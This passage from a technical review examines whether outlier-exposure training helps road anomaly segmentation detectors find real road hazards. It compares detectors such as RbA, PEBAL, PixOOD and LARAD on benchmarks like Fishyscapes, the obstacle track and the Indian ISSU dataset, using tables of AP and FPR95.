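To measure the harm done by the background class directly, Ilyas and colleagues left 2,741 of the painted outliers in the images without labels. AP on the anomaly track fell from 26.0% to 20.0% for one detector and from 29.3% to 20.1% for another. When they removed the same outliers from the images instead, AP fell by less than one point. An annotator who leaves odd objects unlabeled in a detection dataset is therefore training the detector to miss them.

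In a class-by-class comparison, the painted outliers lowered AP on the known classes from 40.8% to 38.8%. Bicycles lost 3.5 points and trailers 3.2, while cars lost 1.2 and pedestrians 0.9. Part of this loss is avoidable, because the painting had replaced 37% of the labelled bicycles and a third of the trailers, which left the detector fewer examples to learn from. Buses are also rare, but none were replaced, and they lost only 0.7 points.

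Using fewer outliers reduced the loss in accuracy further. Compared with training without outliers, using a quarter of the painted images lowered AP on the known classes from 40.4% to 40.0% and raised AP on the obstacle track from 12.0% to 46.4%. Using the full set raised AP on the obstacle track by another 2.3 points but lowered it on the known classes by another 1.3 points.

The length of training affected accuracy on the known classes more than the number of outliers did. Between the first and fourth passes over the data, AP on the known classes rose from about 34% to 41%, while AP on Lost and Found fell from 36.1% to 27.5%. A developer who stops training when AP on the known classes is highest would therefore get a detector that is worse at finding lost cargo than one stopped earlier.

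## Whether training outliers cover real road hazards

The training loss of an outlier-trained detector includes only pixels from known classes and training outliers. Training therefore determines the anomaly score on streets and on outliers such as COCO objects, but not on a hazard that resembles neither. Two detectors with the same training loss can score such a hazard very differently.

Suppose a detector describes each patch of road by two numbers, $u$ for how strange its texture is and $v$ for how sharply an outline separates it from its surroundings. Plain asphalt has $u = v = 0$, and the COCO objects pasted in as training outliers have $u = v = 1$. The scores $u$, $v$ and $(u+v)/2$ all equal 0 on asphalt and 1 on the outliers, so the training loss is the same for all three. A grey steel plate on the road might have $u = 0.1$ and $v = 0.9$, which would give it scores of 0.1, 0.9 and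 0.5, respectively.

The usual reply is that networks learn something like $v$. Shoeb and colleagues describe this as a broad notion of "objectness", which would let a network trained on sheep and sofas react to a steel plate because all three are objects that don't belong on the road. They still regard overfitting to the training outliers as the main risk. Hölle and colleagues built their evidence-based detector partly because real unknown objects have different features from the stand-ins. Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025), in *PixOOD*, reject stand-ins altogether. They argue that choosing stand-ins means assuming what form an anomaly can take, which contradicts the meaning of "anomaly".

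Finding out whether training outliers cover real road hazards requires tests on objects that nobody had in mind when choosing the outliers. The loss alone is not enough, because the score on a new hazard also depends on the network's design and on what the network learned before outlier training.

### Objects that appeared after the detector was finished

In the 2021 journal version of Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues scored each detector only on editions of the Web dataset whose object pictures had appeared online after the detector's submission, so its developers couldn't have matched their training outliers to the test. From January 2020 they also pasted known objects such as cars and people into the images, which penalises a detector that merely reacts to pasting.

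The results support the reply, since the best detector on every test set was trained with outlier data and was at least 38% better than any detector that wasn't. Two of the outlier-trained detectors, the outlier head from Bevandić's group and SynBoost, performed well on the web objects. SynBoost combines uncertainty estimates with a comparison between the camera image and a reconstruction of it.

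The support is weaker for real obstacles. The web objects are photographs of real things, but Blum et al. pasted them into the scenes. SynBoost was the best detector on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the part of the benchmark with real objects on real streets. Blum et al. and Vojíř et al. count it as outlier-trained, but Shoeb et al. list it as a method without outlier exposure. The detectors trained without outliers were also weak by current standards, since none used features from a model like DINOv2.

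The Dirichlet network was trained on Cityscapes void pixels, and its results varied greatly between web editions. Blum and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted to particular kinds of object. They also found training with this loss unstable, which could by itself produce erratic scores. Either way, the failure is weak evidence about networks trained on dozens of COCO classes, because void pixels are a narrow set of outliers.

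### High scores on one test set, low scores on the next

PEBAL looks like a clearer case of poor coverage. Its AP is 92.4% on the pasted objects in Fishyscapes Static but only 5.0% on the real objects in the obstacle track. It also reached 78.3% on the real objects in Lost and Found, so the low score can't be because it only recognises pasted objects.

Lost and Found and the obstacle track differ more in their streets than in their objects. Shoeb and colleagues note that Lost and Found has the same lighting, camera settings and region as Cityscapes, whereas the obstacle track, with its night and snow scenes, is a considerable domain shift from Cityscapes. Their survey also shows that some detectors without any outlier training do far worse on the obstacle track than on Lost and Found. In the table, Lost and Found is the filtered version and all figures are AP / FPR95 in percent. JSRNet and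 its successor DaCUP learn to reconstruct the appearance of the road and flag whatever they reconstruct badly. Embedding density is Blum and colleagues' score for how unusual a network's internal features are.

| Detector | Outlier training | Lost and Found | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | no | 85.1 / 4.5 | 88.9 / 0.3 |
| DaCUP | no | 81.4 / 7.4 | 81.5 / 1.1 |
| UEM | yes | 81.0 / 1.5 | 94.4 / 0.1 |
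| RbA | yes | 79.3 / 22.6 | 95.1 / 0.08 |
| DenseHybrid | yes | 78.7 / 2.1 | 87.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy training | yes | 77.9 / 9.7 | 85.1 / 0.8 |
| JSRNet | no | 74.2 / 6.6 | 28.1 / 28.9 |
| Embedding density | no | 61.7 / 10.4 | 0.8 / 46.4 |

Embedding density's score falls from 61.7% to almost zero. The method uses no training outliers, so it can't have overfitted to them. Unfamiliar streets are a more likely cause, and they could equally explain most of PEBAL's steep drop. The other detectors trained with outliers score higher on the obstacle track than on Lost and Found.

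RbA's results are harder to attribute to domain shift, because its false positive rate is almost 300 times higher on the more familiar streets. RbA confidently mislabels some unknown objects, such as the toy car, and pasted outliers don't prevent such errors. If these objects make up slightly more than 5% of the unknown pixels, they alone can push FPR95 this high.

PixOOD was trained without outliers and has the highest AP on Lost and Found in the survey, but the survey has no results on that dataset for UNO, EAM or Mask2Anomaly. Shoeb and colleagues' entropy-trained network, which also uses DINOv2, had an AP of 85.4% and an FPR95 of 1.2%. Outliers therefore seem to have added almost nothing to AP here, but they may have cut false alarms to about a quarter of PixOOD's rate.

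### What the test sets contain

Image counts overstate the variety of hazards in both the obstacle track and the filtered Lost and Found. The obstacle track has 388 labelled instances but only 31 distinct obstacles, so each obstacle appears about 12 times on average. The filtered Lost and Found has 1,709 instances from seven categories, or about 244 per category. With so few kinds of object, a detector's score can depend heavily on whether it detects one of them.

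Overlap between training outliers and test objects is most obvious in Fishyscapes Static. Its pasted objects come from 12 Pascal VOC classes: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and television. COCO has a matching class for each, so a detector trained on all suitable COCO objects has been trained on the same kinds of object that appear in the test.

PEBAL removes the overlap by excluding every object type in the test sets from its training objects, and it still did extremely well on Fishyscapes Static. Training it on a single COCO class lowered its AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found by only about four points. Both results suggest that the exact kind of object matters little, although on Static a network could also use traces left by pasting objects into the images. The evidence lacks a test that removes one kind of object at a time from training and measures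 detection of that kind on a real road, with everything else unchanged.

The test scenes are also narrow. Shoeb and colleagues call them "under-complex" and attribute this mainly to the safety rules for recording. Researchers can put a box on an empty road but can't let a mattress fall off a truck in dense traffic, so the tests contain few partly hidden or moving hazards. A detector that relies on complete outlines might miss a sheep partly hidden behind a parked car.

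### Hazards on Indian roads

Crash totals don't help much in judging whether training outliers cover real road hazards. The US estimate that Pinggera and colleagues cite shows that debris is a serious problem, but not which objects drivers hit or how those objects would have looked on camera.

Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues provide a better record in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*. They took images from existing recordings of Indian traffic and labelled unknown objects on the road or within about two metres of it, none of which had been placed there for a test. Their dataset, ISSU, has 980 test images taken in the same way as its 3,436 training images. It also has 1,140 labelled frames from consumer dashcams.

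The hazards include tyres, bins, water tanks, construction material, barricades, animals, fruit from roadside stalls, traffic cones, rope, and piles of stone, mud and sand. COCO covers the animals and some of the fruit, but it has no class for most of the rest. The hazards also include deep potholes and trenches left by road maintenance. Learning to recognise out-of-place objects in general may not help a model detect these, because they are holes in the road rather than objects on it.

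ISSU also leaves out some unknown objects. Laskar and colleagues marked common objects such as auto-rickshaws as void in both training and testing, so missing them doesn't lower a detector's score. A vehicle whose network learned only the Cityscapes classes would still have to handle them.

The next table shows how outlier training affected detection of these hazards in networks trained on Indian streets. All three detectors, even PEBAL, use mask-based networks here. Figures are AP / FPR95 in percent for whole images.

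| Detector | Test images like the training images: without / with outliers | Dashcam: without / with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| RbA | 75.7 / 73.4 → 79.1 / 3.9 | 36.5 / 94.9 → 37.7 / 29.4 |
| EAM | 77.1 / 5.9 → 76.8 / 4.2 | 45.2 / 92.9 → 38.7 / 91.4 |
| PEBAL | 69.9 / 9.2 → 64.5 / 4.4 | 32.4 / 92.6 → 23.6 / 24.7 |

Outlier training raised AP for RbA but lowered it for PEBAL and, slightly, for EAM. It reduced FPR95 in every case, so it mainly helped with the hardest hazard pixels. Much of RbA's drop in FPR95 from 73.4% to 3.9% comes from images taken in poor light. In daylight, its FPR95 was 5.6% without outliers and 3.4% with them.

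These gains are much smaller than those on the older test sets, where outlier training sometimes doubled AP. This may be partly because mask-based networks learn from void pixels even without added outliers, and the void pixels in images of Indian streets probably show a wider variety of odd objects than those in Cityscapes.

### New streets, small objects and poor light

Laskar and colleagues also tested networks trained on Cityscapes instead of Indian streets. The test hazards stay the same, so this comparison largely separates the effect of unfamiliar streets from that of unfamiliar objects. The figures are again AP / FPR95 in percent, on the 980 ordinary test images.

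| Detector | Outliers | Whole image: Indian → Cityscapes training | Road only: Indian → Cityscapes training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | no | 75.7 / 73.4 → 43.3 / 97.3 | 92.7 / 77.5 → 62.4 / 99.1 |
| RbA | yes | 79.1 / 3.9 → 56.4 / 80.7 | 95.8 / 1.7 → 76.1 / 68.9 |
| UNO | yes | 71.4 / 3.0 → 55.5 / 92.9 | 94.0 / 1.2 → 66.3 / 90.8 |
| PixOOD | no | 20.3 / 39.4 → 11.4 / 73.7 | 93.1 / 4.3 → 92.3 / 5.1 |

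When trained on Indian street images, RbA and UNO detect the hazards on the road very well, although stones, rope and water tanks look nothing like most of the usual outliers. When trained on Cityscapes images instead, they lose 20 to 28 points of AP on the same hazards. For these two detectors, unfamiliar streets evidently hurt detection more than unfamiliar objects do. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the streets, because changing the street images also changes the void pixels, but it is the most direct evidence on this question.

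Outliers helped more on unfamiliar streets, raising RbA's AP by 13 points after training on Cityscapes, compared with about three after training on Indian streets. But even with outliers, the Cityscapes-trained detector had to flag 80.7% of known pixels to find 95% of hazard pixels (its FPR95), and at that threshold the mIoU of the known classes fell from 57.5% to 11.9%. When limited to flagging 5% of known pixels, it still found 79% of hazard pixels. Most hazard pixels therefore stand out even on unfamiliar streets, and the high FPR95 comes from a difficult minority.

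Zeng and Tomite (2024), in *Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds for Anomaly Segmentation of Complex Driving Scenes*, suggest that changes in light or road surface can distort anomaly scores. A network computes the logit of a class by comparing a pixel's features with a fixed weight vector for that class. A change in the scene can move the features of ordinary road away from the "road" vector, which lowers the logit and raises the anomaly score. It can also move the features of an unknown object closer to a known class. Training with more outliers doesn't directly correct this, because the problem starts with the known pixels.

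Their remedy works on the finished network. It makes each pixel's features more like those of similar pixels in the same image, by repeating the step

$$m_{t+1} = \alpha S\,m_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_0,$$

where $m_0$ holds the original features, $S$ gives more weight to pixels that resemble each other, and $\alpha$ sets how far the features may move from where they began. A patch of oddly lit road then shares its features with the rest of the road. Zeng and Tomite report consistent improvements for existing outlier-trained detectors. The method depends on pixels of one kind still resembling each other, so it would help less where every part of the road has shifted in the same direction.

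The camera affects detection almost as much as the country does. With Indian training images, RbA's AP fell from 79.1% on ordinary test images to 37.7% on dashcam frames, and its FPR95 rose from 3.9% to 29.4%. Part of this drop may be due to the hazards, which also differ between the dashcam clips and the other test images.

Small objects are a separate difficulty, even on streets like those in the training data. The table gives object-level F1, in percent, on the ordinary ISSU test images after training on Indian data. EAM and RbA were trained with outliers.

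| Size of hazard in pixels | PixOOD | EAM | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 to 16 × 16 | 22.4 | 17.2 | 11.9 |
| up to 48 × 48 | 43.6 | 39.7 | 32.7 |
| up to 112 × 112 | 51.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| larger | 20.3 | 68.2 | 69.9 |

RbA's F1 is about 60 points lower for the smallest hazards than for large ones. Training with more kinds of outlier wouldn't obviously change that, since a tyre that covers 100 pixels has little texture or shape to recognise. PixOOD is better with small hazards but poor with very large ones, which it tends to split into separate segments.

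RbA's AP fell only slightly, from 79.6% in daylight to 75.4% in rain, fog, dawn or darkness, but its FPR95, which is more sensitive to the hardest pixels, rose from 3.4% to 74.4%. EAM's FPR95 in the same poor conditions was much lower, at 14.7%. The usual outlier photographs don't reproduce the headlights, raindrops and windscreen wipers that appear in images taken in these conditions.

### Familiar objects in the wrong place

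A traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but an obstacle in the middle of the lane. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that pasted foreign objects can't teach a network this difference, because training on them rewards it for spotting unusual texture. In the earlier example, such training favours the score $u$ over anything that depends on position.

They therefore built outliers from background objects that already stand beside the road in Cityscapes, cutting them out, placing them on the road and relabeling them as anomalies. People then removed images with impossible results, such as floating objects. This left more than 6,000 training images, called Logic-6K. The cut-outs have the same camera and lighting as the rest of Cityscapes, so only their position and perhaps their edges distinguish them from normal objects.

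Mu and colleagues trained a detection branch on a frozen segmentation network and added training data in stages. AP on RoadAnomaly was 89.4% with pasted COCO objects. Adding KITTI-AR, a set of more realistic road anomalies, raised it to 92.1%, and adding Logic-6K raised it to 94.1%. Some of the last gain could come from more training images, since they didn't try adding an equal number of COCO images instead. RoadAnomaly also consists largely of animals, rocks and other foreign objects, so it is a poor test of whether the network had learned that cones and bins don't belong in the lane.

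On the hidden benchmark images, LARAD scored 96.6% AP on the anomaly track and 90.6% AP on the obstacle track, with an FPR95 of 0.07% on the latter. It was weaker on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, with 77.8% AP and 11.6% FPR95. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the many tiny, isolated obstacles in that dataset, which scene layout does little to help detect. Their detector also flagged a carriage and some distant mountains. The carriage belongs to none of the Cityscapes classes, so whether it counts as a false alarm is debatable, but the mountains are not a road hazard.

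### Detectors that need no outliers

A detector can avoid the choice of outliers by measuring how far a pixel lies from known examples. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) did this with the nearest neighbours of each pixel's features. It reports that, among detectors without auxiliary outliers, only DaCUP and NFlowJS, which trains on generated patches, did better on the obstacle track at the time.

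PixOOD is a stronger version of the same approach:

1. A frozen DINOv2 computes the features of each image patch.
2. For each known class, PixOOD stores up to 1,000 typical feature vectors and measures the distance from the new patch to the nearest one.
3. A small classifier computes the logit of the class.
4. The distance and the logit place the patch on a plane. PixOOD compares how likely that position is for known patches with how likely it would be under a very broad distribution, which stands for everything unknown.
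5. It converts the ratio into the share of known training patches that a threshold at this value would accept.

A threshold of 0.95 on the score from the last step would flag 5% of the known patches. Developers can therefore set a limit on false alarms without examples of unknown objects, though a new city or camera can still push false alarms above that limit. PixOOD still makes an assumption about unknown objects, because the broad distribution must have some shape, but it does so in a two-dimensional plane rather than through example objects such as sheep and sofas.

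In a test on three road datasets, Vojíř and colleagues got a mean AP of 94.8% by combining the two coordinates, compared with 73.9% from the classifier's softmax confidence alone and 81.1% from the distance alone. Storing a single average vector per class instead of up to 1,000 vectors lowered the combined score to 88.1%, because one average can't represent parts as different as a car's wheel and its windscreen.

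Some comparisons involving PixOOD are confusing because it has two different versions. The road version treats everything except road and sidewalk as unknown, while the unified version uses all 19 classes. The table compares both versions with outlier-trained detectors and gives AP / FPR95 in percent.

| Detector | Outliers | RoadAnomaly: road only | RoadAnomaly: whole image | Fishyscapes Lost and Found: road only | Fishyscapes Lost and Found: whole image |
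|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD, road | no | 96.4 / 4.3 | 42.0 / 55.9 | 93.6 / 0.5 | 9.6 / 59.4 |
| PixOOD, unified | no | 92.7 / 7.8 | 84.1 / 10.9 | 81.2 / 2.8 | 69.4 / 4.8 |
| RbA | no | 89.8 / 16.5 | 78.7 / 11.8 | 74.7 / 15.1 | 61.8 / 18.7 |
| RbA | yes | 93.0 / 9.0 | 85.4 / 6.9 | 86.0 / 2.9 | 66.2 / 6.1 |
| EAM | no | 89.0 / 17.9 | 69.4 / 13.4 | 64.9 / 16.7 | 53.5 / 28.3 |
| EAM | yes | 96.4 / 2.3 | 69.5 / 7.7 | 93.7 / 0.8 | 82.7 / 4.0 |
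| UNO | yes | 96.8 / 2.3 | 88.5 / 7.4 | 93.6 / 0.7 | 81.9 / 1.3 |

On the road alone, PixOOD matches the best outlier-trained detectors. Across the whole image, it comes close to them on RoadAnomaly but trails EAM and UNO by more than 12 points on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Its scores of 96.4% and 93.6% are road-only results from a version that doesn't work elsewhere in the image. Mu and colleagues list these scores beside whole-image scores for other detectors, which makes PixOOD look about 12 points better on RoadAnomaly and 24 points better on Lost and Found than its unified version.

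For a vehicle that only has to detect obstacles in its lane, the road-only figures may be the relevant ones. But they depend on a reliable outline of the road, and a network that supplies this outline can make mistakes. On the anomaly track, where unknown objects can be anywhere, PixOOD's FPR95 is 54.3%, compared with 2.0% for UNO.

The table also shows roughly how much outliers add. EAM gained 29 points of AP on whole Lost and Found images and none on RoadAnomaly, while RbA gained four on the first and seven on the second. The EAM networks were also trained on different street images, so EAM's large gain isn't due to outliers alone.

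Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, use no further training. They start from Maskomaly's anomaly map and add a search for gaps in the road mask. In their Mask2Former network, the mask of one particular query always covers the road. They trace this mask's outline, fill it in, and treat any gap inside as a possible obstacle. CLIP then compares each gap with descriptions such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If no description of a known class fits well enough, the gap gets a high anomaly score.

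This works well on isolated obstacles. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP rose from 17.2% with Maskomaly to 67.4%. It reached 75.0% when Yan and Elger added general prompts such as "something unusual in a driving scene". They call this the highest AP on that dataset, but their comparison leaves out EAM and UNO, which Vojíř and colleagues list at about 82%. False alarms also remain high on several sets:

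| Validation set | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 75.0% | 11.2% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 65.4% | 31.6% |
| RoadAnomaly | 75.6% | 28.9% |
| Anomaly track | 92.9% | 2.9% |
| Obstacle track | 93.2% | 0.4% |

The last two sets have only 10 and 30 images. The method also fails if the network includes an obstacle in the road mask, because that leaves no gap to examine. Because the method relies on fixed query numbers, developers who retrain the network would have to find the right queries again. Finding the ones inherited from Maskomaly requires images of unknown objects.

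Using language doesn't by itself remove the need for outliers. He et al. align a mask-based network with CLIP's descriptions of the known classes, but they also fine-tune it on COCO objects. The final score gives a weight of 0.7 to the network's confidence and 0.3 to two kinds of similarity with the text. Their AP is higher than Mask2Anomaly's on the anomaly track (95.1% against 88.7%), lower on the obstacle track (91.0% against 93.3%) and almost the same on RoadAnomaly. The descriptions of "sky" and "vegetation" help to suppress false alarms in the background, which the obstacle track doesn't score.

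All these detectors are free of outliers only in a narrow sense. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, which must include many tyres, cows and traffic cones, and DINOv2 was also trained on a very broad collection. Neither model had labels marking such objects as out of place on a road, but both had the objects in their training data. The detectors' ability to distinguish a lost tyre from asphalt may therefore come as much from those pictures as from the distance measure applied to the models' features.
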